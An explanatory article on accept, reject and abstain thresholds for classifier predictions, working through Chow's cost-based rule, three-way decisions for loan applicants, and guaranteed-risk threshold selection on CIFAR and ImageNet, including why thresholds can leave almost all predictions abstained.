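# Accept, reject and abstain zones for deep-learning predictions, and why thresholds can leave almost all outputs abstained

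## How two thresholds sort predictions into three zones

Selective classification, known in older work as the reject option, lets a model withhold an answer when its prediction is likely to be wrong. It dates back to work on character recognition that C. K. Chow published in 1957. In the simplest version, each prediction has a score, and a single threshold on that score separates the predictions people use from those they set aside. Two thresholds create three groups: predictions to accept, predictions to reject as probably wrong, and those in between, on which the system abstains. Developers want such rules in medical diagnosis, credit scoring and other fields where a wrong output can be worse than no output. However, some ways of setting the thresholds put nearly every prediction in the middle group, so someone else has to handle almost all the cases.

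### From an input to a score

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, gives the example of a system that names the breed of dog in a photograph, with husky, labrador and dachshund among the possible answers. A deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations tuned on labelled examples, turns the photograph into one raw number per class. These raw numbers, the logits, can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function converts them into non-negative numbers that sum to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the entry for class k is

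p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the logits for husky, labrador and dachshund are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the softmax vector (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The prediction is the class with the largest entry, here husky.

This vector can be turned into a score in several ways. The most popular score, according to *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), is the highest probability, 0.665. Another is the gap between the top two probabilities, 0.420. A third uses entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all the classes, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum (1.10 for three classes) when all are equal; for the husky vector it is 0.83. Higher entropy indicates more uncertainty, so the score is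 the negative of entropy, which makes a higher score again mean that the prediction is more likely to be right.

These scores can rank the same predictions differently. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares the vectors (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22), which give the same predicted class. The first ranks higher by highest probability (0.60 against 0.55) and by entropy, but the second ranks higher by the gap between the top two probabilities (0.32 against 0.21). In practice the choice of score may matter little. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a mid-sized image network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that highest probability and entropy put the 10,000 test images in almost exactly the same order.

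All softmax scores share a weakness because the softmax entries sum to one whatever the input. The dog-breed network still divides all its probability among breeds when shown a teapot. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for withholding an answer: ambiguity, where the input lies in a region the model cannot sort reliably, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. They point out that a model trained only to tell classes apart can flag ambiguity but carries no information about how unusual an input is.

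### Acceptance, rejection and abstention

Two thresholds, one higher than the other, divide the range of scores into three zones. A prediction falls in the acceptance zone if its score is at or above the upper threshold, in the rejection zone if it is at or below the lower threshold, and in the abstention zone if it is between them. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 rule for deep networks that has this same form.

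If "husky" falls in the acceptance zone, the system outputs the label and its users act on it. In the rejection zone, the system discards the label, either because the dog is probably another breed or because the photograph may not show a dog at all. In the abstention zone, the system neither accepts nor rejects the label, and the case usually goes to a person or another model, which is called deferral. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys both kinds of deferral. A rejected prediction may also need review, but its reviewer knows that the label is suspect, whereas after an abstention the reviewer knows only that the score fell between the two thresholds.

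The word "reject" causes confusion because different literatures use it for different acts. In the reject-option literature, including the surveys by Hendrickx and colleagues and by Ruggieri and Pugnana, to reject is to abstain. If a tumour classifier outputs "malignant" and the output is rejected, the system gives no diagnosis, but this does not imply that "malignant" was false. Yao's framework in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions* (2013) also has two thresholds and three regions, but it accepts or rejects the claim that an object meets some condition. If the condition is "this tumour is malignant", rejection means deciding that the tumour is benign, which is a definite answer and may be correct. The undecided cases move to a further stage with more information, much as a doctor orders more tests before deciding whether to treat.

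For deep networks, the zones sort predictions by whether they are judged correct, so rejecting "malignant" means judging that output to be wrong. This applies Yao's scheme to the condition "the prediction is correct". With two classes, the result is much the same as judging the input's class directly, since a wrong "malignant" implies "benign". But with ten classes, ruling out one label leaves nine candidates, or none if the input belongs to no class on the list. Authors' terms vary, but it is sensible to use "reject" when a prediction is judged wrong and "abstain" when no judgement is made.

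### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk describe how a pair of thresholds performs. Coverage is the fraction of all predictions that are accepted. Selective risk is the fraction of accepted predictions that are wrong. Both can be calculated by hand from the ten invented predictions in the table, where the zones follow from a lower threshold of 0.45 and an upper threshold of 0.75.

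| Prediction | Score | Outcome | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | acceptance |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | acceptance |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | acceptance |
| 4 | 0.88 | wrong | acceptance |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | acceptance |
| 6 | 0.72 | right | abstention |
| 7 | 0.61 | wrong | abstention |
| 8 | 0.55 | right | abstention |
| 9 | 0.42 | wrong | rejection |
| 10 | 0.35 | wrong | rejection |

Six of the ten predictions are right, so a system that used them all would have an error rate of 40%. With these thresholds, the system accepts five of the ten, for a coverage of 50%. One of those five is wrong, so the selective risk is 20%. This is half the original error rate, but half the predictions go unused. Both rejected predictions are wrong, and two of the three abstentions are right.

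Raising the upper threshold to 0.90 while keeping the lower one unchanged leaves only predictions 1 to 3 in the acceptance zone. Coverage drops to 30%, selective risk drops to zero, and the abstention zone grows from three predictions to five. The system now abstains on the one error, prediction 4, but also on prediction 5, which was correct but had a lower score. Selective risk can also rise as the threshold increases. At an upper threshold of 0.85, the system would abstain on prediction 5 but still accept prediction 4, raising selective risk from 20% to 25%. The risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, shows these increases.

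The lower threshold involves a different trade-off, since raising it reduces abstentions but can cause correct predictions to be rejected. If the upper threshold returns to 0.75 and the lower one rises from 0.45 to 0.60, prediction 8 moves from abstention to rejection. Only two cases are then left without a verdict, but prediction 8 was correct. Coverage stays at 50% and selective risk at 20%, because neither depends on how predictions below the upper threshold are split between abstention and rejection. Narrowing the abstention zone from below therefore appears to have no downside when only coverage and selective risk are reported. Detecting the mistake requires a separate measure, the share of rejected predictions that were correct, which is one in three here.

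### Where thresholds come from, and what a score has to get right

It is easy to see where a threshold should go in the table because the outcomes are known, but in use they are unknown. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples from training, called the calibration set, run the network on them, and set the thresholds where the results look acceptable. For instance, to accept 30% of predictions, Ruggieri and Pugnana describe placing the threshold at the 70th percentile of the scores in that set. The training examples are unsuitable because a network can fit them so closely that its scores on them look far better than they will on new inputs. Gogulapati used 45,000 images to train the network, set aside 1,000 others for choosing thresholds, and kept the 10,000 test images separate from both. The network got only 81 of those 1,000 wrong, so even a sizeable labelled set contained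 few of the errors the thresholds were meant to catch. The procedure also assumes that later inputs resemble the calibration set.

"Calibrated" has a related but separate meaning. A score is calibrated if it matches how often predictions with that score are correct, so 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, require this at every level t, meaning that the probability of a correct prediction given a score of t equals t. Many deep networks don't meet this requirement because they are overconfident. On one of Gogulapati's held-out sets, each prediction's highest probability averaged 0.981, while accuracy was 92.4%.

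Sorting predictions into zones depends on the order of the scores. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes the ideal score as one that ranks all correct predictions above all incorrect ones. Such a score could be badly calibrated and still allow a perfect threshold. In the ten-prediction example, the scores average 0.717 but only 60% of the predictions are correct, so the scores are overconfident. Squaring every score lowers the average to 0.560, much closer to the 60% accuracy. But squaring leaves the order unchanged, so if the upper threshold is squared as well (from 0.75 to 0.5625), the system accepts the same five predictions, including the same incorrect one. Conversely, a score of 0.60 for every prediction would be perfectly calibrated on these ten but useless for sorting them, since any threshold would accept all of them or none.

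Rabanser and Papernot argue that, in general, recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change which predictions are accepted at a given coverage. They measure the effect of poor ordering by comparing it with a perfect ranking, which for a model with 60% accuracy would allow 60% coverage with no errors. At 50% coverage, the ten predictions have a selective risk of 20%, rather than the perfect ranking's zero, only because prediction 4 is ranked too high. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. It can reorder predictions slightly, but in their experiments on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, it improved calibration considerably and left the shortfall from the perfect ranking largely unchanged.

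In Gogulapati's counts, adding a third measure to a combined confidence score improved calibration but worsened ranking. The original score used highest probability and entropy, and the added measure was how far an image's internal features lay from those typical of its predicted class. The average gap between estimated and observed error rates fell from 0.0261 to 0.0192, but errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions rose from 8 to 34. The calibration gain is too small to rely on, and all the results come from a single trained network, but the loss in ranking was well beyond what the choice of test images could explain.

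Calibration still matters when someone fixes the threshold as a probability in advance, as in Chow's rule, where the threshold depends on the penalty for an error relative to the penalty for abstaining. If the threshold comes from labelled examples, a good ranking is often enough, as Hendrickx and colleagues note.

### No accepted predictions, no errors

Suppose a cautious developer sets the upper threshold for the ten predictions at 0.99, and none of them reaches it. The system accepts no predictions and makes no errors among them, so coverage is zero and selective risk is zero divided by zero. Researchers disagree on what value to report in this case. Gogulapati leaves it undefined and warns against replacing it with zero. Yao, in the three-way framework, sets the error rate of an empty region to zero. Rabanser and Papernot set the accuracy at zero coverage to zero, which amounts to an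 error rate of 100%.

Giving every prediction the same useless score of 0.60 would also produce no errors under a threshold of 0.99. Random scores would do the same if the threshold were high enough. A low error count alone therefore doesn't distinguish a method that recognises its mistakes from one that accepts almost no predictions. Hasan and colleagues concede that a model could raise its accuracy by turning away most of its inputs, and Hendrickx and colleagues call a model that is accurate but rarely makes a prediction inadequate for practical use. The problem can arise even when the acceptance zone isn't empty. At an upper threshold of 0.97, the system accepts only prediction 1, which is right, and its developer could truthfully report 100% accuracy on accepted predictions even though nine cases in ten got no usable answer.

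## Thresholds derived from the costs of errors, from 1957

Penalizing abstentions as well as errors removes the incentive to avoid errors by accepting almost nothing. Once both penalties are fixed, the thresholds follow from a short calculation. A high abstention rate is then no longer suspect in itself, since it may give the lowest total penalty.

### Chow's rule

Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines for reading printed characters, and worn printing and noise in the equipment could distort them. Chow's 1957 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), treats reading a character as a statistical decision. The designer assigns a cost to each outcome in advance, and the best system has the lowest expected cost. This system has one channel for each character and an extra one for abstention. Chow also proposed a criterion that needs no costs,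 under which the best system has the lowest error rate for a given abstention rate.

In the simplest version a correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d, a number between 0 and 1. Let p_max be the probability of the likeliest class for some input. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p_max, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − p_max. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth. Abstention is therefore cheaper when 1 − p_max > d, which rearranges to

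p_max < 1 − d

This is Chow's rule. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error (d = 0.1), the system answers only when the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.9. It would therefore abstain on the husky photograph, whose highest probability is 0.665. At d = 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.6 and the system would answer "husky". The most likely of K classes always has a probability of at least 1/K, so the system never abstains once d exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten.

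With two classes, the single threshold on p_max is already a pair of thresholds. Write p for the probability of the first class, so that the second has probability 1 − p. The larger of the two falls below 1 − d exactly when

d < p < 1 − d

At d = 0.1, the system answers "first class" when p is 0.9 or more, answers "second class" when p is 0.1 or less, and abstains in between. The two thresholds are symmetric about 0.5 because both kinds of mistake cost the same.

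Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added a general relation between the two rates, which makes it possible to work out the error rate from the abstention rate alone. Suppose d rises very slightly from some value s. The inputs that now get an answer are those whose error probability is almost exactly s, so they add errors equal to s times their share of all inputs. If R(s) is the abstention rate at price s, adding up these contributions gives the share of all inputs that the system gets wrong:

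E(d) = −∫₀ᵈ s dR(s)

In a two-class task where p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the abstention rate is 1 − 2d and the formula gives an error rate of d². At d = 0.1, the system abstains on 80% of inputs and gets 1% of all inputs wrong. It answers only 20% of inputs, so the selective risk is 5%. At d = 0.25, it abstains on half the inputs, and the selective risk is 12.5%. If the probabilities are exact, calculating these figures requires no labelled examples.

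Chow's rule can also be used to calculate the cost ratio that a threshold implies. An upper threshold of 0.999 is justified under the rule only if an error costs a thousand times as much as an abstention, whether the threshold comes from a cost estimate or from an extreme score in the calibration set.

### Unequal costs and three verdicts

Mistakes often differ in cost. A bank may lose more by lending to someone who defaults than by turning away someone who would have repaid. From 1990 onward, Yao and colleagues developed a version of the calculation for such cases, called decision-theoretic rough sets. Rough set theory groups objects whose recorded descriptions are identical. Among loan applicants with the same record, the share who repaid serves as the probability that a new applicant with that record will repay.

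*Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) sets out the method with six losses, one for each combination of an action and the truth or falsity of the claim. The first letter of each symbol gives the action (P for accepting the claim, B for deferring, N for rejecting it), and the second gives whether the claim is true (P) or false (N). The table gives invented losses for the claim "this applicant will repay".

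| Action | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | λ_PP = 0 | λ_PN = 10 |
| Defer to a loan officer | λ_BP = 1 | λ_BN = 1 |
| Reject | λ_NP = 4 | λ_NN = 0 |

If p is the probability that the claim is true, accepting has an expected cost of λ_PP p + λ_PN (1 − p), and deferring has an expected cost of λ_BP p + λ_BN (1 − p). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the upper threshold, α. The same comparison between deferring and rejecting gives the lower threshold, β:

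α = (λ_PN − λ_BN) / [(λ_PN − λ_BN) + (λ_BP − λ_PP)]

β = (λ_BN − λ_NN) / [(λ_BN − λ_NN) + (λ_NP − λ_BP)]

The formulas assume that deferring costs at least as much as a correct verdict and less than a wrong one. For the bank, α = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and β = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.8 goes to the loan officer, because deferring costs 1, while accepting would cost 10 × 0.2 = 2 on average and rejecting would cost 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. In *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, Yao interprets the two thresholds as tolerances for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. The bank tolerates up to a 10% chance that an applicant it accepts won't repay, and up to a 25% chance that one it refuses would have repaid.

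An abstention zone exists only if α is greater than β, which requires

(λ_PN − λ_BN)(λ_NP − λ_BP) > (λ_BP − λ_PP)(λ_BN − λ_NN)

The left side is the product of the savings from deferring instead of making each of the two mistakes. The right side is the product of the losses from deferring instead of giving each of the two correct verdicts. For the bank, the left side is 27 and the right side is 1. If the loan officer's time cost c instead of 1, the thresholds would be α = 1 − c/10 and β = c/4, and the zone between them would be 1 − 0.35c wide. The zone vanishes at c = 2.86, where both thresholds equal 0.714. At higher c, the bank should decide every case itself, accepting applicants whose repayment probability is above 0.714 and rejecting the others.

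At the other extreme, free deferral (c = 0) gives α = 1 and β = 0. Liu and colleagues note that these values reduce the model to the original rough set theory, which accepts a claim about a group only if it holds for every known member and rejects it only if it holds for none. One defaulter among a thousand otherwise identical applicants then sends the whole group to the loan officer. A developer who assigns no cost to human review gets the same rule, so the system decides only the cases it is certain about.

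The cost of deferral can also depend on the facts. In Liu and colleagues' case study of oil exploration, deferral means paying for further analysis before deciding whether to drill, and the costs include income the money could have earned elsewhere. One type of oilfield has thresholds of 0.40 and 0.17, and another has thresholds of 0.65 and 0.62. Given a 35% chance of oil, the company should investigate the first field further and walk away from the second. If the second field has no oil, walking away at once earns $8 million more than deferring. The abstention zone for that field is only 0.03 wide, compared with 0.23 for the first.

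For deep networks, the claim is "this prediction is correct", and the choice of score affects whether any prediction can fall in the rejection zone. If the score is a calibrated highest class probability, it cannot be below 0.5 in a two-class network, so with β = 0.25 the network would reject nothing and abstain whenever the score is below 0.9. With four classes, the score falls to 0.25 only in an exact four-way tie. A rejection zone therefore needs many classes, a higher β, or a score that can also drop for other reasons, such as an input unlike the training data.

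### The same thresholds under three distributions

The costs of errors determine where the abstention zone begins and ends, but the number of cases inside it depends on the classifier's probabilities. Suppose three banks face the same losses and so use the same thresholds, 0.25 and 0.9, and that half the applicants at each bank would repay. The banks differ only in how well their records separate applicants who would repay from those who would not.

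The beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe all three. Two parameters control its shape. With both at 0.5, the curve is U-shaped, and most applicants have repayment probabilities near 0 or 1. With both at 1, it is flat (the uniform distribution). With both at 10, it peaks at 0.5, and about two-thirds of applicants fall between 0.39 and 0.61. The table assumes all the probabilities are calibrated.

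| Distribution of probabilities | Accepted | Abstained | Rejected | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), mass at the ends | 20.5% | 46.2% | 33.3% | 0.646 |
| Uniform | 10.0% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 0.825 |
| Beta(10, 10), mass in the middle | 0.0004% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.999 |

The banks have the same costs, thresholds and proportion of good applicants, but the first bank's computer decides more than half the cases and the third bank's decides fewer than one in a hundred. Nearly all of the third computer's decisions are refusals, and it accepts about four applicants in a million.

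Near-total abstention is the best policy for the third bank, given its losses and its information. Accepting everyone would cost it 5 per applicant on average, rejecting everyone would cost 2, and sending everyone to the loan officer would cost 1. The rule costs 0.999. The last column shows that the classifier saves this bank only 0.1% compared with having no classifier, while the saving at the first bank is 35%. Moving the third bank's thresholds would replace reviews that cost 1 with verdicts that cost more. To reduce abstentions without raising its costs, the bank needs better evidence about its applicants or mistakes that cost it less.

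### When the probabilities are wrong

These thresholds depend on accurate probabilities, and in practice a network's softmax output is usually used as the estimate. *Learning to reject meets longtail learning* lists Chow's rule, as a confidence threshold, among the common approaches to abstention. Overconfidence moves the network's probabilities towards 0 and 1, out of the abstention zone, while underconfidence moves them towards the middle.

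Overconfidence can change zone sizes a lot. Suppose true repayment probabilities are uniformly distributed, but an overconfident network squares the odds. An applicant with true odds of 3 to 1 (a probability of 0.75) gets reported odds of 9 to 1 (0.9) and therefore a loan. Abstentions fall from 65% to 38%, and acceptances rise from 10% to 25%. But when the loans come due, the default rate among accepted applicants is 12.5% instead of 5%, and the average cost per case rises from 0.825 to 0.964.

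An underconfident network that reports the square root of the true odds has the opposite effect. Only applicants with true odds of at least 81 to 1 are now accepted, so acceptances fall to 1.2% and abstentions rise to 89%. The average cost is 0.909, also higher than with accurate probabilities, but the excess comes from unnecessary reviews instead of bad loans. Neither distortion changes the order of the applicants. Temperature scaling can undo both, since dividing a two-class network's logits by 2 takes the square root of the odds and dividing them by 0.5 squares the odds.

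Scores can cluster in the middle because the network is underconfident or because it lacks information, and labelled outcomes show which remedy is needed. If 90% of the applicants with scores near 0.75 repay, the network is underconfident, and recalibration will move cases out of the abstention zone. If 75% of them repay, the scores are accurate and recalibration won't help. More training data may not help either. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that some inputs remain ambiguous however many examples a model learns from, for instance because the records lack a feature that would separate the classes.

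Errors in the probabilities can also differ from class to class, and then no single threshold is right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, pointed out that Chow's proof of optimality assumes exact probabilities. For example, a system that identifies crops from the air might report 0.9 for a group of fields it labels "sugar beet", of which 80% are sugar beet, and 0.8 for a group it labels "carrots", of which 90% are carrots. With accurate probabilities and a threshold of 0.85, it would accept the carrots and abstain on the sugar beet. With the reported probabilities, it does the reverse. If the threshold is raised to 0.95, the system abstains on both groups, and if it is lowered to 0.75, the system accepts both. Separate thresholds of 0.95 for sugar beet and 0.75 for carrots restore the right decisions.

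Fumera and colleagues therefore gave each class its own threshold. Their algorithm starts with thresholds so low that the system never abstains. It then tries raising each one by various amounts and keeps the change that adds the most accuracy per additional abstention. It stops when no further change improves accuracy without pushing the abstention rate over the user's limit. They acknowledge that this search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

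They tested the method on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, covering five classes: sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. They trained two classifiers on 5,124 of the pixels and tested them on the other 5,820. One classifier was a small neural network, and the other labelled each pixel by its 21 nearest neighbours. For abstention rates up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold with both classifiers.

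The comparison favours their method, however, because they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels that they used to measure accuracy, and five thresholds can fit the peculiarities of a dataset more closely than one. Their theory guarantees only that, for any abstention rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's rule. This must be true because setting all five thresholds to the same value reproduces Chow's rule. The crop example shows that a real gain is possible, but measuring it would require a third set of pixels. The method also needs more labelled data than a single threshold does, because each class threshold has to be estimated from that class's examples alone.

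### Choosing a threshold without stating the costs

The most common objection to cost-based thresholds is that people rarely know the costs. Liu and colleagues call estimating the losses a main difficulty in applying the method. In *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (2019), Franc and Prusa give medical diagnosis as a field where the cost of abstaining is hard to state. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023), Franc, Prusa and Voracek add that errors and abstentions may be measured in different physical units. A hospital might measure missed diagnoses in years of life and referrals in hours of a specialist's time, with no agreed way to convert one into the other.

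The uncertainty matters because the sizes of the zones are sensitive to the cost of a review. The next table varies that cost and keeps the bank's other losses fixed.

| Cost of a review | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Abstained, uniform | Abstained, Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.95 | 82.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 65.0% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 30.0% | 49.8% |
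| 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| 3 | none | none | 0% | 0% |

If applicants' probabilities follow the humped distribution, a bank's system should abstain on nearly all of them when a review costs 1, but on only half when it costs 2, with almost all of the rest refused. A bank unsure which cost is right can't say how often its system should abstain.

Franc and Prusa reply that a developer can specify something other than costs and arrive at the same kind of rule. In the target-risk formulation, the developer sets a maximum selective risk and seeks the highest coverage within that limit. They proved that when the probabilities are known, this problem and the cost-based one have the same optimal strategies, which accept inputs whose expected loss from answering is below some threshold and abstain on those above it. The 2023 paper extends the result to a third formulation, in which the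 developer sets a minimum coverage and seeks the lowest selective risk. This is close to the second criterion that Chow proposed in 1957.

In the two-class task with uniform probabilities, an abstention penalty of 0.1, a maximum selective risk of 5% and a minimum coverage of 20% all lead to the same rule, which is to answer when the likelier class has a probability of at least 0.9. An accepted input can have an error probability of up to 10%, above the 5% target, because the target applies to the average, and inputs with error probabilities near zero offset those near 10%. Franc and Prusa write the error-probability threshold as the target risk plus a non-negative amount that depends on how the risks are distributed. Here that amount is 5 percentage points.

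One difference arises when many inputs have exactly the same risk. Suppose half the inputs have an error probability of 2%, the other half 10%, and the target is 5%. Accepting only the first half gives a selective risk of 2%, which leaves room to accept more, but accepting everything gives 6%, which exceeds the target. The optimal strategy accepts the first half and a random 60% of the second, for a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of exactly 5%. Under the cost-based formulation with an abstention cost of 0.1, answering and abstaining have the same expected cost for the second half, so accepting any proportion of it is equally good. Such ties have little practical effect when scores vary continuously.

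The equivalence answers only part of the objection. It removes the need to assign a loss to abstention, but if one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, the developer still has to say by how much. With uniform probabilities, the bank could reach its thresholds of 0.25 and 0.9 by requiring an average loss of at most 0.5 on the cases it decides itself, but calculating that loss still requires valuing a default at 10 and a lost customer at 4. A target risk also implies a loss for abstention, even if nobody states it, and the implied loss changes with the data. If the two-class task had Beta(10, 10) probabilities instead of uniform ones, the same 5% target would imply an abstention loss of about 0.055 instead of 0.1, and the system would answer fewer than one input in ten million. A developer who chose 5% because it sounded reasonable might never have agreed to that abstention loss.

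Franc and Prusa also address the lack of accurate probabilities. Since a good ranking is enough, a model can learn a ranking score directly. For each wrong prediction, their training objective counts the examples ranked level with it or below it, including itself, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. In the earlier table of ten predictions, the mistakes are in fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth place, so they add 7, 4, 2 and 1, or 14 in total. A perfect ranking would put all four mistakes at the bottom, for a total of 10. On ten benchmark classification problems, Franc and Prusa report that scores learned this way gave better abstention rules than two standard alternatives, the probabilities from logistic regression and the distance from a support vector machine's decision boundary.

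Even with a good ranking, developers still have to find the threshold. The exact threshold for a target risk depends on the full distribution of risks, which they can only estimate from a finite calibration set. Methods that guarantee a risk level for deep networks have to allow for the error in that estimate.

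## Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate for deep networks, from 2017

A calibration set is only a sample, so a threshold can look safer on it than it is. If 2% of the accepted predictions in the calibration set are wrong, the true error rate might be 1% or 4%. Methods with a guarantee therefore use a pessimistic estimate of the error rate and accept predictions only while that estimate stays within the target error rate. This reduces coverage, sometimes to zero when labelled examples are scarce.

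El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the balance between errors and answers the risk-coverage trade-off and looked for algorithms to control it. They analysed noise-free problems, in which some candidate classifier makes no mistakes. That assumption is not guaranteed to hold for deep networks used in image recognition. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead took a trained network, errors included, and searched for a threshold on its score that would keep the selective risk below a chosen limit.

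### Selection with guaranteed risk

Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, takes a score, a calibration set, a target risk r* and a small failure probability δ. It searches for the lowest threshold at which it can certify that the selective risk is below r*, with a probability of less than δ that the certificate is wrong. That probability is over random draws of the calibration set. If many developers each drew their own set and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, fewer than one in twenty should get a false certificate.

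Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled examples, a target risk of 2% and δ = 0.05. The algorithm sorts the examples by score and first tries the threshold that accepts the top 500. Say two of these are wrong, an observed error rate of 0.4%. The algorithm then asks how high the true rate could be if the sample happened to be a lucky one. For n accepted examples with k errors, it finds the rate b that solves

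Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, summed over j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer when the true error rate is b. Any rate above b would make so few errors less likely than δ′, so b serves as an upper bound. Here it comes to 1.84%, which is below the target.

Since the threshold passes, the algorithm lowers it to accept 750 examples, halfway between 500 and the full set. If 11 of these are wrong, the bound is 3.0% and the threshold fails. The algorithm then tries 625. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes log₂ m steps for m examples, rounded up, which is ten steps for 1,000 examples.

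With ten attempts, there are ten chances that a bad threshold will look good because of a lucky sample. The algorithm therefore divides δ by the number of steps, so δ′ is 0.005 in this example, and the ten failure probabilities add up to at most 0.05. The published proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but after the first step the search uses labels it has already seen to choose the next threshold. Gogulapati avoids this problem by fixing all the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label and dividing δ among all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size in the study.

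Any score can be used, because the bound is calculated from error counts and doesn't require the score to be a probability. A poor score lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the bound. The algorithm sets only an upper threshold, so the system abstains on everything below it and has no rejection zone. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

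### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, image networks that were standard at the time, with the highest probability as the score and δ = 0.001. They set the thresholds using about 5,000 images for each CIFAR task and about 25,000 for ImageNet, and tested on equal numbers. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the five classes the network rates most likely.

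| Task | Network | Target risk | Coverage | Selective risk on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.13% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
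| ImageNet, top-5 | ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

At a 2% target, the system abstained on 15% of CIFAR-10 images and 79% of CIFAR-100 images. The two tasks had the same design and δ and about the same number of calibration images, so the rule and the amount of data can't explain the gap. The CIFAR-100 network made far more mistakes, with a selective risk of 24% even when it abstained on the least certain eighth of the images.

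Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the highest class probability with a dropout score, which measures how much the output varies when the network is run repeatedly with random parts switched off. On the ImageNet top-1 task at 60% coverage, selective risk was 10% with the highest probability and more than 20% with the dropout score. The two scores performed almost identically on both CIFAR tasks.

However, the published bounds are tighter than the formula allows. At the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the system accepted about 3,910 calibration images and got about 31 of them wrong. With δ = 0.001 divided over 13 steps, the binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. The test errors stayed below the target in all 38 reported settings, so the coverage figures are a fair record of what the networks could do. But these counts don't justify the stated 99.9% confidence,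 and justifying it would have required accepting fewer images.

### When no threshold can pass

The smallest possible bound for a given number of accepted examples comes from a sample with no errors. The sum then has a single term, (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′, and solving for n gives the number of error-free accepted examples needed to certify an error rate b:

n = ln δ′ / ln(1 − b)

The table shows this formula's results at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), with δ undivided, split over ten steps, or split over 315 rules as in Gogulapati's study.

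| Error rate to certify | One threshold | Ten steps | 315 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 | 84 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 171 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 871 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 | 8,744 |

A developer with 1,000 labelled examples who wants an error rate below 0.1% can't certify any threshold. Even if the network gets all 1,000 right, the bound on its error rate is 0.30% for a single threshold and 0.53% with δ split over ten steps. The figures in the table are minimums. A single error among the accepted examples raises the number needed from 2,995 to 4,742, and a system that accepts only half its inputs needs twice as many labelled examples.

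When every attempt fails, the halving search raises the threshold to the highest score in the calibration set. With 1,000 examples, the algorithm returns a threshold that accepts about one later prediction in a thousand, and an upper bound of 99.5% on its error rate. A developer who checked only the threshold might not notice that it had missed the target. Gogulapati's procedure instead returns "not certified" and abstains on everything.

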